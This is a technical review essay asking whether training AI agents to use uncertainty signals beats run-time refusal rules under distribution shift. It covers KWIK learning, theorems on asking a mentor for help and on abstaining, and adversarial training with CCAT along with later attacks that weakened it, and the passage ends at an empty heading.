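# Whether AI agents that know what they do not know should be trained differently

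## Where the question comes from and what would answer it

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and they tend to do worse in situations that differ from those examples. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will transcribe noisy speech badly, and it will often assign high confidence to the words it gets wrong, so users and other programs cannot identify the bad transcripts by their scores. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe this failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and some of them had encountered it while training their own recognisers. The observation is ten years old, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence about the recognisers people use now.

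Many learning systems can produce an uncertainty signal, a number or statement indicating how likely the system is to be wrong. Developers usually use this signal after training, in rules for when the system should stop, refuse or call a human. It is less settled whether the signal should also change the training itself, and whether a system trained that way copes better when conditions change.

### Two research agendas from 2016

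Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution of inputs in training and p* for the distribution in use. Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. They want a system that often performs well on p*, and that knows when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. "Knows" here means that the system has an uncertainty signal that rises when errors become more likely. A system can meet one goal without the other. A speech recogniser cannot perform well on audio too distorted for anyone to transcribe, but it can still report a high expected error. People use "robustness" for both goals, so the word always needs a qualifier to show whether it means maintaining performance or avoiding confident errors when inputs shift from p₀ to p*.

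A confident error by a speech recogniser produces a bad transcript, but an agent, a system that chooses actions, can do more harm. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that moves from factory floors to an office and brings its harsh cleaning materials, or that meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

An agent also has options that a recogniser lacks. If it can estimate how reliable its own perceptions are, it can gather information to resolve its doubt, for example by moving closer to the speaker in a noisy room. It can also experiment where little is at stake, such as by trying a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting, or seek out practice in conditions it handles badly, such as accented speech. Amodei and colleagues proposed all three, observed that the agent-training methods of the day did little of this, and called it a "mostly unexplored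 challenge". They suspected that the popular test environments were too simple to require such subtle behaviour, and suggested building one in which an agent must interpret speech as part of a larger task and learn how to respond to its own estimate of its transcription errors. A rule that only halts the robot will not move it closer to the speaker. Somebody has to program or train that behaviour, so the proposal already leans towards changing the training.

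The other agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls its version of the problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means training a system to detect cases that its training data do not settle and tell its users about them. The paper illustrates the problem with a story, labeled a parable, in which the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well on few examples. Then the researchers noticed that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The point does not depend on whether this happened, and a footnote adds a case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich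 recalled from his own laboratory, where a classifier sorted bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

In the tank story, two hypotheses, "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness", fit every training photograph equally well but give different answers for a bright photograph of an American tank. A learner that has kept both hypotheses can detect the conflict and ask for a label, which settles it, while a learner that has kept only the brightness hypothesis detects no conflict and answers "Soviet". Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that asks, and thought this would probably require larger training sets and "different training techniques". One candidate they discuss is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner may decline to answer.

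*The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's catalogue of research topics for a conference, says in almost the same words that a learning system should detect and report cases that its training data leave underdetermined. The catalogue borrows heavily from both 2016 agendas, so the agreement adds little independent support. Its definition covers only detecting and reporting such cases. Separate entries scattered further down cover what the system should do next, including choosing the policy with the least bad worst case and altering the trained model until it meets chosen safety properties.

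### The terms, with examples

Training adjusts a system to lower a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave the right answer. If a speech recogniser gives "sheep" 90% and "ship" 10%, and the speaker said "sheep", the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the speaker said "ship", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. This loss penalises confident errors heavily, but only on the data used in training. A developer who trains only on clean recordings lowers the average loss on those recordings, and nothing in the training keeps the system from being overconfident on noisy ones.

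Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of a list of right answers. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores what happened), and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. A cleaning robot, for example, might get one point for each mess it removes. The rule it learns for choosing its next action based on what its camera shows is called its policy. Rewards affect how cautious the robot becomes as well as how skilled. If asking a human takes time and never leads to more points, training will push the policy away from asking, even when the robot understands little about the mess in front of it.

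*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, makes the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or noise in the data, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can remove. Someone about to toss a fair coin should say 50% for heads, even after a thousand tosses. Someone with a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed may also say 50%, but a hundred tosses would change the answer. A single probability does not distinguish the two cases, even though asking for help is far more useful with the bent coin.

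A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A confidence signal can be poorly calibrated and still be useful. Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a model that always states 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is miscalibrated, but rejecting every answer below 0.85 would remove all of its errors and none of its correct answers.

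An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and disagreement among them signals uncertainty. Suppose five networks learn from the tank photographs, and on a cloudy picture of a Soviet tank three answer "American" and two "Soviet". The split suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. According to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), ensembles of deep networks often give practical and reasonably calibrated uncertainty estimates. But if all five networks learned to classify by brightness, they will agree on the same wrong answers.

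### A rule added afterwards, or a different training

*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a paper on wireless systems, compares two drivers in fog to illustrate what it means to use uncertainty. One drives slowly however thick the fog is. The other senses the visibility and adjusts the fog lights to match. The first driver tolerates uncertainty without measuring it, which is sensible when no measurement is available. Everything that follows concerns systems like the second driver, which have some measure of their uncertainty and use it.

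Developers can use a system's uncertainty signal while the system is running or while it is being trained. A run-time rule acts on the signal from outside and leaves the trained system unchanged. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer and an autonomous vehicle that sounds an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle. Uncertainty-aware training uses the signal to change how the system learns. Developers can change the loss or reward, the training data, or the behaviour they teach, and Zhang and colleagues describe a language-model method for each. In the first, developers can, for instance, change the loss or reward so that the model scores better when it reports higher uncertainty on answers that turn out wrong. In the second, they use the signal to choose which examples the model learns from.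 In the third, they train the model to abstain when its uncertainty is high, then restore its general abilities in a further round of training.

Run-time rules need no retraining, and an engineer can adjust the threshold in an afternoon. Such a rule is enough for Plaut's model, with its 0.9s and 0.8s. But somebody has to set the threshold on data from familiar conditions, and the gap between right and wrong answers may not be in the same place elsewhere. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes triggers for robots that run on models combining vision, language and action. The triggers use the model's uncertainty to decide when to call for help, and they performed worse under a limited shift. One of the methods was conformal prediction, which sets its threshold from past cases to keep errors below a chosen rate, but guarantees that rate only if new cases resemble the old ones. After the shift, it still caught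 most of the moments when the robot needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its accuracy was close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that threshold rules are simple but brittle, and that training, though expensive, makes agents more aware of uncertainty and better at adapting to new domains. They may well be right, but their comparison does not establish this, because the methods differ in more than whether they involve training. In their discussion of when an agent should call a tool such as a search engine, one method triggers the call when the agent's sampled answers vary too much in meaning, while another fine-tunes the agent on special data and uses a different internal score. If the fine-tuned agent does better, the reason could be the training or the score.

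### The case for simply training on more

A rival answer, which needs no uncertainty signal, is to train on so much variety that little is unfamiliar. This handles the opening example, because noisy and accented speech are no longer a shift once they are in the training set. Amodei and colleagues report that one of them had found that a speech recognition model that worked on many training distributions also worked on new ones. Anyone proposing a more elaborate method should have to show that it works better than this.

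It is hard to know what to add. The Future of Life Institute catalogue recommends extra variations where they apply, but notes that developers often do not know in advance which way conditions will drift. Reweighting existing data cannot make up for missing inputs. The standard correction multiplies the weight of each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs common in use count for more. If an input never occurred in training, p₀(x) is zero and there is no example to reweight. Collecting data from the new conditions may not help either. In *INSIGHT*, adding such data to the training set did not consistently make the help triggers more robust.

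Varied training also does not teach an agent to treat situations outside that training differently. *Meta-training* is training across many tasks so that an agent learns to adapt to each new one. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes agents from ordinary meta-training as acting in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". They weigh the possibilities by the odds they learned in training, without allowing for the chance that those odds no longer hold.

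Plaut's more basic reply is that some shifts leave the right action undetermined by the training data, however well the system learned from it. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, and now a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and everything the robot has seen is consistent with all three, so more practice at making coffee will not help. Plaut grants that a developer could add vases to the training set, but no developer could add every object and circumstance, and some future situations were not possible at the time of training.

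How many cases the training data leaves undetermined depends on what counts as training data. A robot whose controller began as a language model has, in effect, read a great deal about vases and how people feel about broken ones. Plaut makes the related point that, for a language model, a situation can be new relative to the last stage of training but familiar from the vast text used in the first. So broad training shrinks the set of undetermined cases, probably by a lot, but some remain. For example, the robot can't learn from any amount of text whether the owner of this particular vase was about to throw it out.

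In earlier experiments, Plaut and collaborators let game-playing agents ask for help and tool-using agents quit a risky task. Plaut argues that somebody has to supply the missing information, and that constant human supervision is too slow and expensive, so developers should train agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. The vase example shows that the robot should stop and ask, but not that it must learn to do so in training. A run-time rule that halts the arm whenever an unfamiliar object appears would save the vase just as well.

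### Three questions for each case

That leaves a matter for experiment, and the same three questions apply to every method:

1. What is the uncertainty signal?
2. What in training changed because of it: the loss or reward, the data, or the behaviour taught?
3. Under distribution shift, did the result beat a run-time rule that used the same signal?

A poor uncertainty signal makes a method less reliable, however developers use the signal. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran four language models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. Even confidence that is accurate at each step is not enough to estimate the chance that a long task succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps succeeds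 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20). If all the errors occur in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run are linked, so the chance of completing the whole task could not be calculated from the step-by-step figures alone.

The comparison with a run-time rule is the hardest part. "The same signal" has to mean the same kind of measurement, such as the disagreement among five models, taken from each system separately, because training may change the readings. Both systems should also decline equally often, since a system can make fewer confident errors, and so look safer, merely by refusing more. They can then be compared on how often each is right when it answers or acts, and on how much of the task it completes.

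Finally, the shift must be one that neither system was trained on. If developers add noisy recordings to the training set and then test on similar noise, a good result is evidence that broad training helps, regardless of what they did with the uncertainty signal.

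## Learners allowed to say "I don't know", and what is proved about them

If a learner may decline to answer, a useful guarantee must limit both how often the learner declines and how often it is wrong. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets both limits in the KWIK framework, which Taylor and colleagues later discussed as a possible approach to the tank problem.

A KWIK learner starts with a class of hypotheses. Each is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and one of them is the true rule. The environment presents inputs one at a time, and the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know". It sees the answer only when it says "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than a chosen margin ε from the truth, and the probability of failure may not exceed a second chosen number, δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also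 stay within a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

The KWIK guarantee does not require new inputs to resemble old ones, because it allows the environment to pick the inputs in whatever order is worst for the learner. Taylor and colleagues imagine Soviet forces that hear about the tank classifier and start disguising their tanks. A guarantee that assumes the same mix of photographs as in training would no longer apply, but a KWIK guarantee would, as long as the true rule is in the class of rules the learner considers.

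### Four explanations for the same photographs

The enumeration algorithm is a KWIK learner for any finite class of hypotheses when the answers contain no noise. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, it predicts that output. If any two disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the answer, and deletes every hypothesis that does not match it.

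Suppose the Soviet tanks in the training photographs all stand in sunshine, on snow, facing left, and the American tanks all stand under cloud, on bare ground, facing right. Four hypotheses fit: the label depends on the tank's shape, the light, the ground or the direction. Shape is the true rule. Here is an unlucky sequence of new photographs:

| New photograph | Shape | Light | Ground | Direction | Answer | Deleted |
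|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, cloud, snow, facing left | Soviet | American | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Light |
| Soviet tank, sun, bare ground, facing left | Soviet | – | American | Soviet | Soviet | Ground |
| American tank, cloud, bare ground, facing left | American | – | – | Soviet | American | Direction |

After three questions, only the shape hypothesis is left, so the learner never asks again. Two hypotheses that disagree cannot both be right, so each "I don't know" eliminates at least one. With four hypotheses, the learner can say it at most three times, and in general the maximum is the number of hypotheses minus one. A luckier sequence could begin with a Soviet tank under cloud, on bare ground, facing right, which would eliminate all three wrong hypotheses at once.

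Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either one is. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and an owner who memorised the outcome for each group might have to say "I don't know" that many times. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so an owner who used enumeration, listing the pairs and ruling out those that contradict what happened, would have to say it at most 379 times.

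A run-time rule could use the same signal by keeping all four tank hypotheses and refusing whenever they disagreed. It would also make no errors, but because it would never delete a hypothesis, it would refuse cloudy photographs of Soviet tanks forever. In this case, learning from the answers reduces the number of questions but not the number of errors.

### How not knowing directs exploration

Li and colleagues developed KWIK with reinforcement learning in mind, where an agent's choices determine what data it sees. In their example, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each stretch of path has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent does not know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. The total cost is 12 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom.

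The agent tries the middle path first because it is the shortest. It learns that a stretch with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might choose weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations. The predicted costs would then be 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom, so the agent would keep taking the middle path and never discover its mistake.

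A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from what it has seen. The bottom path includes a stretch with features [0, 1, 1]. These features equal [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so the stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the whole path must cost 14. The top path includes stretches with features [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the observed stretches can produce. The agent provisionally assumes that these stretches cost nothing, tries the top path, and finds that it is the cheapest. With three features, the agent can take a path that isn't the cheapest at most three times.

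Rmax, an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm, does something similar in larger problems. It counts the result of an action as known once the agent has tried the action often enough to estimate that result, and it steers the agent toward actions whose results are still unknown. In both cases the uncertainty signal changes the training data by sending the agent to places it does not understand.

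### The price of never guessing

KWIK borrows from two older frameworks. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner first receives labelled examples and must then be accurate on new inputs from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution shifts. In mistake-bound learning, the inputs can be anything, but the learner must answer every time and finds out when it is wrong. The total number of mistakes is limited, but the last one may come at any time. KWIK allows arbitrary inputs, as mistake-bound learning does, and requires accuracy, as PAC does, but limits how many times the learner can say "I don't know" rather than how many mistakes it can make.

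Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses whenever it would have said "I don't know". Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can require far more "I don't know" answers than the original learner made mistakes. Suppose a machine has 40 switches and is safe to run only if certain switches are on and certain others are off. A mistake-bound learner can answer "unsafe" whenever it is unsure and make at most 41 mistakes, because each mistake reveals a safe setting, which rules out some of the possible requirements. A KWIK learner cannot guess, and it may face a long series of unsafe settings that each rule out very few possible requirements. For n switches, it may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, or about a million times here. All the mistake-bound learner's errors are false alarms, so it is much the better choice if false alarms do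 little harm.

Noise also increases the number of times a learner may need to say "I don't know". A learner that could observe a bent coin's probability of heads directly would need to say it once. If it sees only tosses, the bound from Li and colleagues is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 738 tosses. After that the learner stops saying "I don't know", because the phrase expresses only epistemic uncertainty. For weighted sums like the path costs, noise raises the bound from d, the number of features, to roughly d³/ε⁴.

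The requirement that the class contain the true rule is harder to meet. If "shape" were removed from the four tank hypotheses, a learner shown a Soviet tank under cloud, on bare ground, facing right would predict "American" without asking, because the other three hypotheses all give that answer. The ensemble whose networks had all learned brightness failed in much the same way. Li and colleagues left open the case where the true rule is missing. Taylor and colleagues describe a later version that tolerates some missing rules, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. When they wrote, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets, and they listed neural networks as a direction for research.

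### Heaven or Hell

At worst, the navigating agent makes one inefficient trip when it tries an unknown path, then starts again. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider mistakes that cannot be undone. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it receives 0 forever. The agent does not know which is which.

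Theorists measure such failures by regret, the expected total reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average loss per step goes to zero. A regret of √T, for example, is 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that picks at random has a regret of about T/2, so its average loss stays at one half however long it runs. A cleverer algorithm would do no better, because an agent can find out what an action does only by taking it.

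Most theory avoids the problem by assuming the agent can always recover, either because the environment resets or because every state remains reachable. Some work instead compares the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell would count as a success by this measure, since every action available to it is equally good.

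### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven solves the problem, but the agent cannot ask about everything, so it needs some way to decide when to ask (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024). That paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues later extended its result to an agent that must also earn reward.

At each step their agent sees the current state and may ask the mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The agent never observes rewards, so it learns only from these demonstrations. Write sₜ and aₜ for its state and action at step t, sₜᵐ for the mentor's state, πᵐ for the mentor's policy and r for the reward. The regret is

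Reg(T) = E[ Σ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and each then continues from wherever its own choices lead. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent enters Hell, the regret is T − 1. The theorem is that, under the assumptions below, some algorithm keeps both the regret and the number of questions growing more slowly than T. As runs get longer, the agent does nearly as well per step as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps. The agent is only as good as its mentor, though, and will follow a mentor who enters Hell.

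The main assumption is *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, for any states s and s′,

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. If they are otherwise alike, the risk of cancer is probably similar, and advice about one should carry over to the other. Without such an assumption, the earlier paper proved, an agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe even with a mentor.

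The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. A default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored demonstrations for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the nearest one is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the demonstration.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

It also asks on a small random share of the steps, and the default learner trains on those answers.

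### Why the proof works

For example, suppose each state is a single number, such as a position on a line, and the agent runs for T = 1,000,000 steps. The figures below leave out constants and a factor that grows slowly with T and depends on how complicated the mentor's policy could be.

The agent asks T^(3/4) random questions, or about 32,000, which give the default learner enough data to limit its wrong proposals to about T^(1/4), or 32. The proof sets the distance threshold at T^(−1/2), or 0.001. When the agent acts on a wrong proposal, it has already seen the mentor take the same action in a state no more than 0.001 away, so local generalization limits the added risk to 0.001L. Thirty-two such errors add at most about 0.03L.

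Unfamiliar states do not cause too many questions either. Except in the few cases where the default learner is wrong, any two states that trigger a question about the same action must be more than 0.001 apart, so only about 1,000 such states fit in each unit of length. Once demonstrations cover the line, the agent has no unfamiliar states left to ask about.

To relate risk to reward, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts: how much worse the agent acts than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. The second part matters more, because the agent can lose all the remaining reward with a single step into Hell. The 0.03L limits how far the agent's distribution of states can drift from the mentor's, and over a million steps that drift can reduce the reward by at most about 32,000L. The *total*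 risk has to shrink as T grows, because a low average risk per step would still allow one fatal error.

The bounds become almost useless with more dimensions. For n dimensions, both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, which allows about 530,000 questions in a million steps. By the same rough estimate, the bound falls to one question per hundred steps only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of data could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

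The theorem supports learning from help. If the agent stopped learning after some initial demonstrations, the distance check would still limit the risk at each step. But unfamiliar states would stay unfamiliar, so the agent might not ask less often over time, and small errors in familiar states would keep adding up. The theorem gives less support to training an agent *to ask*, because the programmer fixes the rule for asking beforehand and the agent learns only what to do. Plaut presents the approach as part of a training process that may continue after deployment, so the usual distinction between training and use does not fully apply.

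### Learning with nobody to ask

Sometimes no mentor is available, or help will arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has already learned a policy for its task. At each step, the agent can commit, which means following the policy, or abstain and receive a reward of zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Unlike a KWIK learner, which sees the answer after saying "I don't know", this agent learns nothing by abstaining.

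The origin is an input that represents fully familiar conditions, and distance from it measures unfamiliarity. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. So if L is 2, committing at distance 5 cannot lose more than 10.

An agent that ignores distance can have infinite expected regret. Suppose half the inputs lie at distance 2, a quarter at 4, an eighth at 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, an agent that always commits on the first input has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem make this mistake because they begin by trying every option at least once.

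However, caution does not always help. If L is 1, the agent runs for 1,000 steps, and every input is at distance 1,000, then committing might either earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. A single trial would show which, but it could lose 999, while never trying could forgo a total of 1,000. The same dilemma appears for any run length T if the inputs are at distance T, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

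Liaw and Plaut get a positive result when each input comes independently from one fixed distribution. Their algorithm draws a region around the origin and divides the space into small cells. Inside the region, the agent commits in each cell until it has enough evidence that committing there does harm. Outside, it always abstains, even where committing would have helped. The region is larger for longer planned runs, because an agent with more steps ahead can tolerate a more harmful mistake and has longer to use what it learns. The region does not expand during a run as the agent gains confidence. As the planned run gets longer, the share of inputs outside the region approaches zero, and regret grows more slowly than T. The bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

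The agent never updates its task policy, which Plaut acknowledges as a limitation. It learns only where to trust that policy, so the method is closer to a run-time rule that learns than to a new way of training the policy. It still has an advantage over a fixed distance threshold, because a strict threshold would keep the agent from ever finding the unfamiliar places where its policy works, and a loose one would let it keep following the policy where it does harm.

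### The distances have to be right

Both results assume that the agent measures distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has. The mentor-assisted agent needs the exact distance from its current state to the nearest relevant demonstration, though not a full map of its state space. If it overestimates that distance, it asks an unnecessary question. If it underestimates, it may copy an action from a very different state, and the proof's limit on harm no longer holds. For example, a measure based mostly on brightness would put a Soviet tank under cloud close to the American tanks under cloud, so the agent would not ask. In practice, several standard detectors did no better than asking at random in the video game CoinRun.

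Plaut and colleagues reply that the states can be any encoding of the agent's situation. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good encoding would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. Local generalization would then hold, but only for an agent whose measure of distance already reflects where the risk jumps, which is a large part of what it needed to learn.

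## Image classifiers trained to lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The mentor-assisted agent needs to measure how far a new situation lies from the ones it has seen, and nobody has a reliable way to do this for photographs. In the late 2010s, two groups of researchers instead trained image classifiers to be less confident on unfamiliar images. The uncertainty signal is the network's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class. The training loss penalises confidence on images that the researchers choose to treat as unfamiliar. In use, the system refuses any image on which its confidence is below a threshold.

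### Adversarial examples and the usual defence

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker can make one with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker works out how the network's loss depends on each value in the image, nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change back if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats.

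The distortions an attacker can use depend on how the limit measures change. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker changes every number by 0.03. The L∞ size of the distortion, which is the largest change to any single number, is 0.03. Its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 1.66. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.66 could instead change two of the numbers from 0 to 1. That distortion has an L2 size of 1.41, but its L∞ size is 1, more than 30 times as large as before. Other attacks limit the sum of the changes (L1) or how many numbers change (L0). A classifier trained to resist one kind of attack may therefore have had no training on distortions like those the others produce.

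Ordinary adversarial training makes such distortions part of the training data. For each image x with label y, it looks for the distortion δ that does the most damage within a limit ε, and trains the network to give the right label anyway:

minimise the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y),

where f(x + δ) stands for the network's class probabilities on the distorted image. This is the standard defence, but it makes classifiers noticeably less accurate on complex images, and the protection carries over poorly to larger distortions and other kinds of attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, set out to fix both problems.

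### A label that fades with distortion

Their method, CCAT, no longer demands the right label on every distorted image. The target moves from the right label towards "all classes equally likely" as the distortion grows. For K classes, the target is

ỹ = λ(δ) · onehot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K, …, 1/K), with λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

Here onehot(y) gives probability 1 to the right class and 0 to the rest, and the exponent ρ sets how quickly λ falls as the distortion grows. With no distortion, λ is 1 and the target is the ordinary label. At the limit ε and beyond, λ is 0 and the target gives every class the same probability.

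With ten classes and a distortion half as large as the limit, λ is 0.5 if ρ is 1. The right class then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and each of the other nine gets 5%. If ρ is 10, λ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the right class gets about 10.1% and the others just under 10% each. A high exponent thus trains the network to lose its confidence well before the distortion reaches the limit.

A simple example shows why this could do less harm to accuracy. Suppose a photograph of a cat is at 0 on a line, a photograph of a dog is at 1, and ε is 1. The dog photograph is then also a permitted distortion of the cat photograph. If ordinary adversarial training uses that distortion as often as the undistorted dog photograph, the training label at that point is "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, so the network's best output is 50% for each. With CCAT, the label is "dog" half the time and an even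 split between the two the other half. The best output is then 75% "dog", so the network still classifies the photograph correctly.

CCAT may also protect against attacks beyond the one used in training. Ordinary adversarial training specifies the network's output only for distortions up to size ε. CCAT trains the network to divide its confidence evenly among the classes at ε, and if the network continues this pattern, it will stay unconfident on larger distortions, though no theorem guarantees that the pattern will continue.

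### Refusing distorted images instead of classifying them

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The networks were trained only on L∞ distortions up to ε, then tested on larger L∞ distortions and on L2, L1 and L0 attacks as well. The comparison networks, including those with ordinary adversarial training, could also refuse images on which their confidence was low, so the experiment compared a changed training method with a run-time rule that also relied on confidence. Stutz and colleagues reported that CCAT's protection carried over to unseen attacks, while the protection from ordinary adversarial training did not. They also reported that CCAT stayed closer than ordinary adversarial training to a normal classifier's accuracy on undistorted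 images.

CCAT trains a network to split its confidence evenly across all classes when an image is heavily distorted. A network that did this exactly could only guess if forced to classify such an image, and with ten classes it would be wrong nine times out of ten. The method therefore relies on refusing images when confidence falls below a threshold, and someone else has to deal with the refused images. This makes it robust only in the sense that it avoids confident errors. An attacker who just wants the system to stop working can distort every image so that the system refuses them all.

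### Attacks on the defence

An ordinary attack is a poor test of CCAT because it looks for any wrong answer, and the threshold removes wrong answers given with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues therefore designed an attack that directly maximises the network's confidence in a wrong class. CCAT flattens the network's output, so small changes to the image may barely alter the network's confidence, and an attack can easily get stuck. Theirs carries momentum from one step to the next and backtracks, keeping a step only if confidence rises and otherwise trying a smaller one. They ran several attacks on each image and counted the worst result.

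That was a serious effort, but a later attack succeeded much more often. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) trained CCAT networks with the original set-up and attacked them in two ways. One was the original attack with backtracking, run for 1,000 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The other also searched for high-confidence errors but tried a range of step sizes. The table gives the percentage of images on which the network made no confident error under each attack.

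| Images | Attack type in testing | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Seen in training | 88.5 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | Unseen | 85.3 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | Seen in training | 64.1 | 45.3 |
| SVHN | Unseen | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seen in training | 43.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unseen | 38.2 | 8.8 |

Under the original attack, CCAT does only 2 to 6 percentage points worse on unseen types, which fits the claim that its protection carries over. Under the stronger attack, it does 36 points worse on SVHN and 19 points worse on CIFAR-10, and very little protection remains. CCAT stays reasonably well protected only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets. Most of the apparent generalisation seems to have come from attacks that missed existing confident errors.

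A few months later, despite this weakness, *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) used CCAT as the benchmark for a new method and described CCAT as reliably rejecting distorted images.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) had already pointed out a mismatch between the probability CCAT trains and the one it uses to reject inputs. In training, the target sets the probability of the *true* class. In use, the true class is unknown, so the threshold applies to whichever class has the highest probability. These probabilities differ only when the network is wrong, which is when the threshold matters most. Suppose a distorted cat gets 5% for "cat" and 90% for "dog". The 5% is suitably low, but the system compares the 90% with the threshold and accepts the image. The paper proposes training an additional output to estimate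 the probability given to the true class, and using that estimate in deciding what to reject. It also notes that plain confidence works quite well as a rejection rule for networks with ordinary adversarial training, and that the additional output can be combined with CCAT.

### Why refusing is not much easier than answering

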